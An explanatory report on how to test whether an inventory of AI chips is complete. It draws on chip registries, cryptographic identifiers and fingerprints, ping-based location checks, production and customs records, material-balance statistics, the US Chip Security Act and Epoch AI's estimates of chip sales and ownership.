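# Testing whether an inventory of AI chips is complete: combining registries, shipment records, cloud data, intelligence and inspections

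## What it means for an inventory of AI chips to be complete

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Developers of the largest models connect thousands of these chips into a cluster, a set of machines under one operator's control. Because such models can't be built without so many chips, researchers and some governments have turned to the chips as a way to oversee large-scale AI. Other resources would be harder to account for because, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little physical space.

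Oversight of this kind starts from a compute inventory, the declared total of AI chips for a company, a country or a group of countries. The usual way to build one is with a device registry, a database with one entry for each chip, giving its identifier, owner, location and status. Owners could instead declare whole clusters, but Baker and colleagues expect entries for individual chips to make checking easier. No comprehensive international registry of AI chips is known to exist, so how to test one is still partly a question of design.

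Chips differ widely in speed, so a count of them can mislead. Inventories therefore often use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts that capacity at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. By the paper's performance figures, a pod of 256 Google TPU v5e chips has a capacity of about 51 H100e, while an Nvidia GB200 rack with only 72 chips has about 164.

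### Correctness and completeness

An inventory is complete if it includes everything that belongs in it, and correct if everything it lists exists and matches its description. Both terms come from nuclear safeguards, and Baker and colleagues say a declaration should be correct and complete.

Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s, with 800 in one hall and 200 in another across town, and declares only the first hall. An inspector reads all 800 serial numbers there and finds every chip where the registry places it. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because it omits the other 200 chips. Repeating the inspection would not reveal them, since the inspector checks only the chips the registry lists. Evidence of the missing chips has to come from another source, such as the manufacturer's sales records or the second building's electricity supply.

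An inventory can also be complete but incorrect, as when the company declares all 1,000 chips but enters fifty of them as an older model.

### Four errors in the record

An omitted chip exists and falls under the reporting rule but has no entry. Some entries match no actual chip, perhaps because a clerk mistyped a serial number or an owner wanted the totals to agree. A duplicate is a second entry for the same chip, made for instance when its owner and the data-centre operator both report it. An outdated entry was once correct, but the chip has since moved, changed hands or been scrapped.

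Strictly speaking, an inventory is incomplete only if it omits chips. Other errors matter to a completeness test because they can hide omissions. Suppose a country holds 1,000 AI chips and a registry has 1,000 entries. Of those entries, 940 correspond to real chips, 25 have no corresponding chip, 20 are duplicates and 15 describe chips that were scrapped last year. The totals match, so comparing them would not reveal that 60 chips are missing from the registry. Finding those chips requires first removing the false entries, then comparing the remaining entries with the country's chips one by one.

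Outdated entries also make national counts wrong when chips are diverted across borders. Diversion is the movement of chips from their declared buyer, use or place to another. Suppose a buyer in one country quietly resells a chip to a firm in a second country, and nobody updates the record. The first country's inventory then has one entry too many and the second country's has one too few. The total in a worldwide registry would still be right, because it would have one entry for the chip.

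### A claim that evidence can test

"The inventory is complete" is too vague to test. A sceptic can always suppose one more chip in one more cupboard, and a defender can always reply that the chip was too old to count. The claim becomes testable once it fixes five things: which chips it covers, on what date, above what reporting threshold, how much hidden capacity it tolerates, and with what confidence it holds. An example would be:

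*On 31 December, AI chips in country A that belonged to clusters above 16 H100e and were absent from the inventory had a combined capacity of no more than 5,000 H100e, with 90% confidence.*

If U is the undeclared capacity that falls under the rule on the chosen date, T is the tolerated amount and c is the required confidence, the claim is that P(U ≤ T | evidence) ≥ c.

The rules for an inventory must specify whether it covers graphics cards that can also run AI models, chips still in their boxes, and broken chips that could be repaired. If a manufacturer's sales figures include all of these and the registry leaves some out, the two totals will differ even though nobody has hidden any chips.

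The inventory date matters because the stock of chips keeps changing. A shipment that left the factory on 20 December and reached its buyer on 10 January was not in any data centre on 31 December. Unless the rule assigns chips in transit to someone, they will look like undeclared compute (chips that fall under the rule but are absent from the inventory).

A tolerance of zero missing chips would be impossible to verify. Baker and colleagues observe that verification methods often rely on random sampling and approximation, which may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. It makes more sense to base the tolerance on what someone could do with the missing chips. Baker and colleagues are concerned with activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, so by that standard a few dozen missing chips would matter little and 5,000 would matter a good deal.

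They suggest that a verifier might accept 90% confidence. This figure is how sure the verifier is of its conclusion, which differs from the chance that its search would find a hidden stock. If a search that would find nine out of ten hidden stocks finds none, more doubt remains about a government already under suspicion than about one with no reason to hide anything.

### Where to set the reporting threshold

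The threshold affects the meaning of the claim more than any other part. Past and proposed thresholds differ by a factor of several thousand. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required operators to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100e on Rahman's figures. A draft international agreement of November 2025, which Rahman describes as the most restrictive proposal in the literature, would require registration of every cluster above 16 H100e.

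An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A country has 160,000 H100e: one cluster of 120,000, four of 5,000, fifty of 200 and a thousand of 10. Its inventory lists only the largest cluster and three of the 5,000-H100e clusters. The table applies three thresholds to this inventory, each with a tolerance of 10,000 H100e.

| Reporting threshold | Clusters under the rule | Of these, in the inventory | Capacity missing | Complete within the tolerance? |
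|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101,000 H100e | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1,000 H100e | 5 | 4 | 5,000 H100e | Yes |
| 16 H100e | 55 | 4 | 15,000 H100e | No |

The rows all describe the same chips. A government could truthfully call this inventory complete under the old American threshold, but a reader who assumed the 16 H100e rule would be badly misinformed.

The thousand clusters of 10 H100e stay outside the rule in every row, and together they hold as much capacity as two of the 5,000-H100e clusters. Whether that is acceptable depends on who controls them, so a threshold also needs a rule on ownership. Baker and colleagues count chips in many places as one cluster if a single entity controls them. If one company owned all thousand clusters, this definition would bring another 10,000 H100e under the rule at the two lower thresholds, and the middle row would change from yes to no.

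A low threshold brings in more owners, and checking small-scale computing could require more precise methods than large-scale checks need and intrude on modest clusters and even consumer hardware. A much higher threshold could miss future projects near the frontier. Baker and colleagues use a threshold of "thousands" of chips, but they allow that hundreds of thousands may prove more practical and expect policymakers to revise the figure over time. Each revision changes what a complete inventory must include, so a finding of completeness under the old threshold does not carry over to the new one.

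A threshold in operations per second also does not account for memory. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends that operators register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing throughput or accelerator memory, which puts the memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes. He includes memory because chips of the same speed can have different amounts of it, and because it affects how large a model a cluster can handle. He says ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers would fall well below these limits. Adding memory would change little for the registry's keeper, since the chip's model determines both figures, but recording the correct model name in each entry would matter more.

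### Hidden clusters and hidden uses

A complete inventory would still not show what the chips are being used for. Baker and colleagues describe two ways that large-scale computing can go undeclared. An operator may use a known cluster for undeclared work, such as training a model overnight on machines that it reports as serving customers, or it may have a cluster that nobody has declared. An inventory test is mainly for finding undeclared clusters. In the overnight example, every chip is listed and in its place, so the evidence of undeclared work would be in usage logs, network traffic or power readings.

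Baker and colleagues distinguish the cluster, meaning the equipment, from the data centre that houses it, and warn that a hidden cluster may be inside a known data centre as well as on its own. A satellite image can reveal an undeclared building, but it is little help in finding an extra row of racks inside a known data centre.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. Unauthorised data centres include not only undeclared clusters but also declared facilities that exceed an agreed size. These declared facilities break the agreement but do not make the inventory incomplete.

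A state could exceed the overall limit while passing both tests if it kept a hidden cluster just under the tolerated size and put a similar amount of undeclared work on its known machines. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer. If the agreement is meant to catch 5,000 H100e of hidden activity, each test could have a limit of 2,500. They also argue that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Verifiers therefore need to detect secret chip purchases as well as check what the declared chips do, since doing only one of these well would achieve little.

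### Who needs the claim

An export-control agency wants to know whether the chips it allowed abroad are still with the buyers it approved. The US State Department checks defence exports through its Blue Lantern programme. Wasil and colleagues describe how it examines transactions before granting a licence, between licence and shipment, and after delivery, and they suggest a similar approach for AI hardware. Because these checks start from a known transaction, they are good at showing that a known item has been diverted. They are much weaker at detecting chips that entered a country without any licence, and the agency would need a completeness claim for those chips.

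A domestic regulator must cover a wider population, every cluster above the threshold on its territory, but it has stronger tools. It can demand records, and the parties with a motive to hide chips are companies and individuals subject to its laws.

That advantage disappears between parties to a treaty. The government that submits the inventory may be the one hiding the chips, and it may control the customs service, the grid operator and the companies whose records would otherwise serve as a check. Baker and colleagues set their standard with this case in mind, and call for methods that work even against states determined to conceal a violation. An inventory that satisfies a domestic regulator may therefore fall well short of what a rival government would accept, even if the claim is worded the same way.

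All three have to draw on evidence from outside the registry, and the available sources measure different things. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods, including remote sensing, customs data and location tracking of chips. Baker and colleagues group theirs into six layers that they consider largely independent. To compare such findings with an inventory, one must first convert each into a number of chips. The table shows what that conversion requires.

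| Evidence source | What it counts | What the conversion to AI chips requires |
|---|---|---|
| Device registries and signals from the chips | A device | Proof that each identifier belongs to one real chip |
| Production, sales and customs records | A shipment | The number and model of chips inside, and where they went after delivery |
| Records of cloud providers and data-centre operators | An operating server | The number of chips per server, and the stock in storage or under repair |
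| Satellite images and electricity data | A building and the power it draws | The share of space and power that serves AI chips |
| Informants, criminal cases and black-market reports | A reported sale, seizure or site | An estimate of the cases that nobody reported |
| Inspections | An object seen by an inspector | Knowledge of the rooms and sites that the inspector did not visit |

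## Device registries and signals from the chips

A verifier compares every other kind of evidence with the registry, so a badly kept registry weakens all of it. When a sales record lists a chip that seems to be missing from the registry, the owner may have hidden the chip, or a clerk may have mistyped its number.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), credits the proposal for a central chip registry to two 2023 papers, one by Shavit and one by Baker, who later led the study by Baker and colleagues.

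### One chip's path through a registry

The table follows one Nvidia H200 through an imaginary registry and assigns each report to the party best placed to know of the event.

| Event | Who reports it | How the entry can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The chip passes its final test and gets an identifier | The chip designer, from the factory's records | The factory sells test samples or rejects that still work, and nobody enters them |
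| A server manufacturer buys the chip | The chip designer | The entry names the first buyer, who will not be the user |
| The manufacturer installs the chip in an eight-chip server, which a cloud company buys through a distributor | The server manufacturer and the cloud company | The distributor sells the server to someone else, and the entry still names the cloud company |
| The cloud company resells the server | The seller and the new owner | Neither reports the sale, or the seller names a buyer that exists only on paper |
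| The new owner moves the server to another city | The owner | The report comes months late |
| The chip breaks and goes to a repair shop | The owner and the repair shop | The shop sends back a different chip, and the entry keeps the old number |
| The owner scraps the chip | The owner and the recycler | The recycler sells a working chip that the registry lists as destroyed |

The first events are the easiest to check, because only a few companies design AI chips and they have their own sales records. But designers often do not sell to the final user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote a 2026 report on chip tracking from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He says a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and that each transaction gives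 smugglers an opportunity. Companies can also lose track of a chip at each transaction without anyone meaning to hide it.

Falsely reporting a chip as scrapped harms the inventory's completeness more than reporting a move late. If a move is reported late, the chip is still listed, and an inspector who visits the old address will notice that it is gone. A false report of scrapping removes a working chip from the inventory, so inspectors no longer have a reason to look for it. The registry's keeper could reduce this risk by keeping closed entries on file and asking the recycler for proof that each chip was destroyed.

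Registering whole servers would take less work than registering each chip. But an owner could then remove the chips, sell them and leave the empty server in its rack, where it would still match its registry entry.

### Matching an entry to a physical chip

A printed serial number is the easiest identifier to check, since an inspector can read it without switching the machine on, but its label is also easy to move. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, defendants in one American smuggling case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. An inspector who checked only the labels could have counted dummies as real machines.

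A cryptographic key is harder to copy. The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and puts a matching public key in the registry. The chip signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature without learning the private key. Nvidia's recent chips include such keys in their confidential-computing functions, which protect a customer's data while the chip processes it.

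Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design these functions to withstand an advanced attacker with physical access to the chip. With laboratory tools such as a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope, an attacker might extract the key. The owner could then put the key in a decoy at the declared site and send the real chip elsewhere.

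Their alternative is to identify a chip by small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. *A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations* (Li, Fu and Luo, 2015) had already proposed deriving signatures from such differences in graphics processors (GPUs), the family that includes Nvidia's AI chips. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) distinguished otherwise identical GPUs through a web browser by measuring how fast their processing units ran.

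Tee and Happel tested the approach on 24 H200s accessed through the cloud provider vast.ai. Their program starts one thread, a small stream of instructions, in each of the chip's processing blocks. The threads race to add one to a shared counter, and the program records the order in which they do it. Over many rounds, the pattern differs from chip to chip. A number called the seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. The verifier sends a new seed every time, so an owner can't replay an earlier answer.

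Each chip ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Tee and Happel treated eight of every ten runs as the registered record and used the other two to identify the chip. Using a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they identified every chip correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

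These are good results for a first test, but it covered only 24 chips. At the low end of that interval, a check of 100,000 chips would misidentify 1,500. Chips also become harder to tell apart as their number grows, and Tee and Happel expect a larger registry to need more fingerprints from each chip. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after a chip travels, restarts or heats up, or that nobody can simulate a chip fast enough to fake its answer.

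Their method also requires someone to take the fingerprints before the chips are sold. For chips already in use, the verifier would have to take the first measurement at the owner's site and make sure it came from the right chip. Fingerprints could still help to correct a registry, because matching fingerprints would reveal that an owner had presented one chip under two serial numbers.

### Measuring distance with a signal

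An identifier does not show where a chip is. The leading method for checking that is ping-based location verification, which works as follows:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
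4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the distance between server and chip is at most v × t / 2. Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay.

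The 1,500 km limit is safer than the fibre limit because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, while an owner with a radio link might send signals faster than fibre allows. Some systems estimate distance from normal internet delays. IAPS warns that owners could use dark fibre, which is spare cable, to avoid congestion on these systems and return replies faster than the verifier expects.

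A ping can prove that a chip is near a server, because no reply can travel faster than light. It can't prove that the chip is far away, because the owner can delay the reply. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away, or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Hainan and part of southern China, but it may still be in a Singapore data centre with a slow connection.

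Pinging a chip from several servers in different places can narrow down its location. IAPS estimates that such methods are accurate to between about 10 km and 1,000 km. Even at 10 km, they could not distinguish two halls in the same town. They may be good enough to assign a chip to a country's inventory, but checking the exact site would take a visit or some other record. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them.

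The ping locates whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip if the key has been stolen. Tee and Happel propose that the chip return its fingerprint instead of a signature, which would make a stolen key useless. This makes the timing harder because their program runs for 2.9 seconds. An owner who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough at the speed of light to hide another 4,350 km between the server and the chip. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and mention overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed) as one way to gain the time.

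### What CSET found

The CSET report, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory-management tools, and geolocation by GPS or pings. A method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The other methods are not secure enough, and some are also too inaccurate or too hard to verify.

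The CSET researchers compared the costs of pings and physical inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each method would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. IAPS had earlier estimated that a ping system that needs only new software would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

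Feldgoise expects pings to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he acknowledges that they have serious limitations. He thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added expense would deter. He also recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

The cost comparison is about diversion and may not hold for a test of completeness. A diverted chip starts out with a known buyer and identifier, so a server can challenge it. A server working from the registry would never find chips that have no entry, but an inspector in a data centre might. Inspections could therefore be worth more to a verifier looking for unlisted chips than the simulations suggest.

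Whether pings are secure enough depends on who is trying to defeat them. CSET assessed them for export controls, where the opponents are often smugglers. IAPS argues that combining pings with a central registry would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state opponents. A treaty verifier has to plan for states, which may well have the laboratories to extract keys.

### Chips that do not reply

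Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips in a country, and another 1,000 chips there were never registered. Servers send a challenge to all 10,000 listed chips. Of these, 9,200 reply fast enough to show that they are in the country, 50 reply too slowly to confirm this, and 750 do not reply.

If the keys are secure, the 9,200 quick replies confirm that those entries describe real chips in the right country. For the 50 slow ones, the verifier can try again from a closer server.

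The 750 missing replies are much harder to interpret. Some of the chips may be in a warehouse or on a repair bench. Others may be in an air-gapped data centre, which has no connection to outside networks. Still others may be cut off by a network fault, or smugglers may have taken them abroad and kept them offline. Someone has to go and look to find out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, proposes periodic on-site audits for offline data centres.

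The 1,000 unregistered chips do not affect any of these numbers because no server sends them a challenge. Even 10,000 perfect replies would support only the correctness of the inventory, not its completeness.

Signals could reveal unlisted chips if every chip had to contact a network before it could work. Mobile phones are a partial precedent. IAPS describes how each phone sends its identification number when it joins a network, and the network blocks the phone if that number is on a list of stolen phones. A network for AI chips could go further and block any chip that is not in the registry.

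Nvidia already runs a more modest system. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025, collects data about the GPUs in a customer's servers and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported during development that the location feature would use signal delays to Nvidia's servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the software can prove a chip's identity cryptographically for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can't do this for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

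The software examines the server it runs on, so it might detect an unlisted chip beside listed ones, but only if the owner has installed it. When the software was optional, Jacobs objected in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to take part.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply, and that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By comparison, Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Buyers of smuggled chips are also the least likely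 to install the software.

Who runs the trusted servers would matter a great deal in a treaty. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, and Nvidia denies that they could. A government with that suspicion would be unlikely to accept an American company as a neutral operator.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon legally require tracking of exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*).

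*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic on-site audits also count, though Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random.

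Besides inspections, the bill would accept company attestations and ping-based signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. These options differ greatly as evidence. An attestation is the company's own word, so it can't independently confirm the company's entry in a registry. Rehman notes that a single mechanism would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose which, so much of the bill's value for verification would depend on that choice.

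The bill deals with missing replies more directly. It would require Commerce to write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Someone would then have to account for each of the 750 chips in the example above.

Section 6(c) comes closest to creating a registry. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Even a compulsory record would cover only part of the world's stock, because it would omit chips that never left the United States, and the tracking requirement would apply to chips already abroad only if their owners re-exported or transferred them.

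The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million over 2026–2031, if Congress provides the money.

The main dispute has been over whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia had been more positive in private. By his account in Newsroom America, the company's representatives said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

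Foster has an interest in the bill, and no one else has confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision of 30 November is better evidence, since a company is unlikely to require its customers to use location software that did not work at all. But it doesn't show whether an owner could fool the software. Trade groups also object on commercial grounds. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that they fear compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and leave more of the market to Chinese competitors.

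In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

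Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that the Act would help officials find diverted chips but would not let them switch the chips off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require operators to have a licence for advanced chips and each chip to verify its licence before connecting. An owner who kept a chip out of the registry might then be unable to use it. Chips sold before such a law would lack the check unless their owners agreed to install it.

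## Production, sales and customs records

A registry lists only the chips that owners and sellers have entered. A verifier can start looking for unlisted chips with the companies that made them, because a chip leaves records in several factories before its eventual owner can hide it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor, while hidden data centres may be hard to detect and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

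### From the wafer to the buyer

A chip factory, or foundry, first prints many copies of a processor's circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. Each copy is a die. A packaging plant mounts one or more dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. After a final test, the finished chip is installed in a server and shipped to a buyer.

| Stage | Who keeps the records | What a verifier can count |
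|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | A few foundries, above all TSMC in Taiwan | Wafers, and roughly how many working dies came from them |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks, which limit how many chips anyone could have built |
| Packaging | TSMC and a few other firms | Assembled chips, including some that will fail the final test |
| Final test | The chip designer or its contractor | Finished chips, by serial number |
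| Server assembly | Manufacturers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo | The chips in each server, and the server's first buyer |
| Distribution | A few large distributors and a great many small resellers | Each sale that the seller reports |
| Transport and customs | Carriers, exporters and customs services | Shipments, by value and broad product code |

A verifier could use the records of a few companies to count nearly all chips at each stage of production through the final test. The final test gives the most exact count because every chip that passes has its own number. Counts from earlier stages are less exact, but the verifier can use them to check the designer's figures.

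Estimating chip production from wafer records requires an assumption about yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a foundry processes 20,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and each chip needs one die. A 70% yield would produce 840,000 chips, and an 80% yield would produce 960,000. A verifier who knew the exact wafer count, but only that the yield was between 70% and 80%, would be unsure whether 120,000 of those chips existed.

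Memory is a useful cross-check because companies other than the chip's designer make it. If a chip needs six stacks of memory and its designer reports a million chips, the memory makers should have supplied about six million stacks. If they supplied 6.6 million, there is enough memory for another 100,000 chips, although the surplus could also be spares, rejects or stock for the next quarter. Timing also affects the comparison, because manufacturers can use components in an earlier quarter than the one in which the chips are sold. The *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI, assigns components to the quarter in which manufacturers used them.

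Outsiders who estimate production from components can be far off. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate from early 2025 that used TSMC's packaging capacity to predict output of Trainium2, Amazon's AI chip. The bank expected 1.1 to 1.4 million chips that year, but the paper later estimated shipments at about 2 million.

After the final test, chips disperse through the chain of sellers that Feldgoise described. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to the final customer. They supply many small resellers around the world. A verifier could therefore learn from a few companies how many chips exist, but would need sales records from many more to learn where they all went.

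### The material balance

A production count becomes evidence about an inventory once the verifier subtracts the chips that have a legitimate reason to be missing from it. Nuclear inspectors keep a similar account of uranium and plutonium. For AI chips, the material balance is:

unaccounted-for quantity = produced − scrapped − in storage or transit − exported − declared

A country that buys chips from abroad would add its imports to its production. The verifier must subtract each chip only once. If 10,000 of the chips in storage are also in the inventory, subtracting both totals understates the number of missing chips by 10,000.

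Leaving out a category of chips leads a verifier to overestimate undeclared compute. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 H200s were in inventory at the start of 2026. A verifier who compared production only with the chips in data centres would have mistaken all of this unsold stock for undeclared compute.

The table shows a balance for an imaginary country. All the numbers are invented, including the standard errors, which give the typical size of the error in each figure.

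| Item | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Scrapped | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| In storage or transit | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Exported | 120,000 | 3,600 |
| Declared in the inventory | 770,000 | 3,850 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **30,000** | **about 13,700** |

The remainder is 1,000,000 − 30,000 − 50,000 − 120,000 − 770,000 = 30,000 chips. If the five errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

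√(10,000² + 6,000² + 5,000² + 3,600² + 3,850²) ≈ 13,700

The gap of 30,000 is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. If the inventory were complete and the errors were normally distributed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. That is suspicious, but the gap gives only a rough estimate of how many chips are missing, with a 90% confidence interval from about 7,400 to 52,600.

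A verifier must also decide in advance how large a gap should trigger an investigation. To limit false alarms to 5%, it would set the trigger at 1.645 standard errors, or about 22,600 chips. If exactly 22,600 chips were hidden, the verifier would miss them half the time, because errors in the records are as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. For a 95% chance of detection, the number hidden would have to be another 1.645 standard errors higher, at 2 × 1.645 × 13,700, or about 45,000 chips. With 30,000 chips hidden, the test would raise an alarm about 70% of the time.

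Even with a perfect count of production, the combined error from the other four records would be about 9,400 chips, and the same test could detect a gap only if about 31,000 or more chips were missing. The least accurate record in this example is the one for scrapping, with an error of 20%. To detect 5,000 missing chips, the verifier would have to reduce the combined error to about 1,500 chips, or 0.15% of production.

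The formula for the combined error also assumes that mistakes are honest and unrelated. An owner who reports 10,000 working chips as scrapped moves them from the remainder to a legitimate heading, and no calculation of standard errors allows for that. A negative remainder would mean that the country has declared more chips than it can have, perhaps because the registry contains duplicates.

### Public estimates of sales and ownership

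Most of the figures needed for a real balance are trade secrets. The most detailed public substitute is a set of estimates from Epoch AI, which start in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other companies.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for computing hardware. It splits this revenue among chip models, relying mostly on remarks in earnings reports and calls, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For 2024, the estimated price of an H100 or H200 is between $25,000 and $32,000, so $10 billion of sales could mean anywhere from 312,500 to 400,000 chips.

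Other companies disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that helps design them and orders their manufacture. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts plus Broadcom's margin. Epoch AI bases its AMD figures largely on one statement, that AMD's AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates.

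Amazon's total draws on a company statement and on estimates of what is inside its largest data centres. You and colleagues note that these estimates come partly from satellite images. A match between satellite evidence and the sales figure for Amazon would therefore not be independent confirmation.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided a rare check on the method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These estimates are close for a calculation from public data, but the Blackwell estimate is 460,000 chips below Huang's figure. That gap amounts to roughly a million H100e, at about 2.3 H100e per chip, the rate implied by Rahman's figures for a GB200 rack.

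Huang's statement also shows how easily a count can go wrong. He said 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting dies, and each chip contains two. A verifier who took his number as a count of chips would have concluded that 3 million chips were missing.

Estimating who owns the chips adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI relies on Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, uses analysts' estimates to help split that half among them, and checks the result against each company's reported equipment spending. It groups all buyers other than Chinese customers and a short list of large companies under "Other". The method does not explicitly model chips smuggled into China. A smuggled chip would be included in total sales, since someone paid Nvidia for it, but assigned to the wrong owner.

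The number of chips a company has bought can be hard to establish, even when the company is large and has nothing to hide. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. According to Epoch AI, Meta has not said which figure is closer to the actual number.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own over 70% of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. These totals go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

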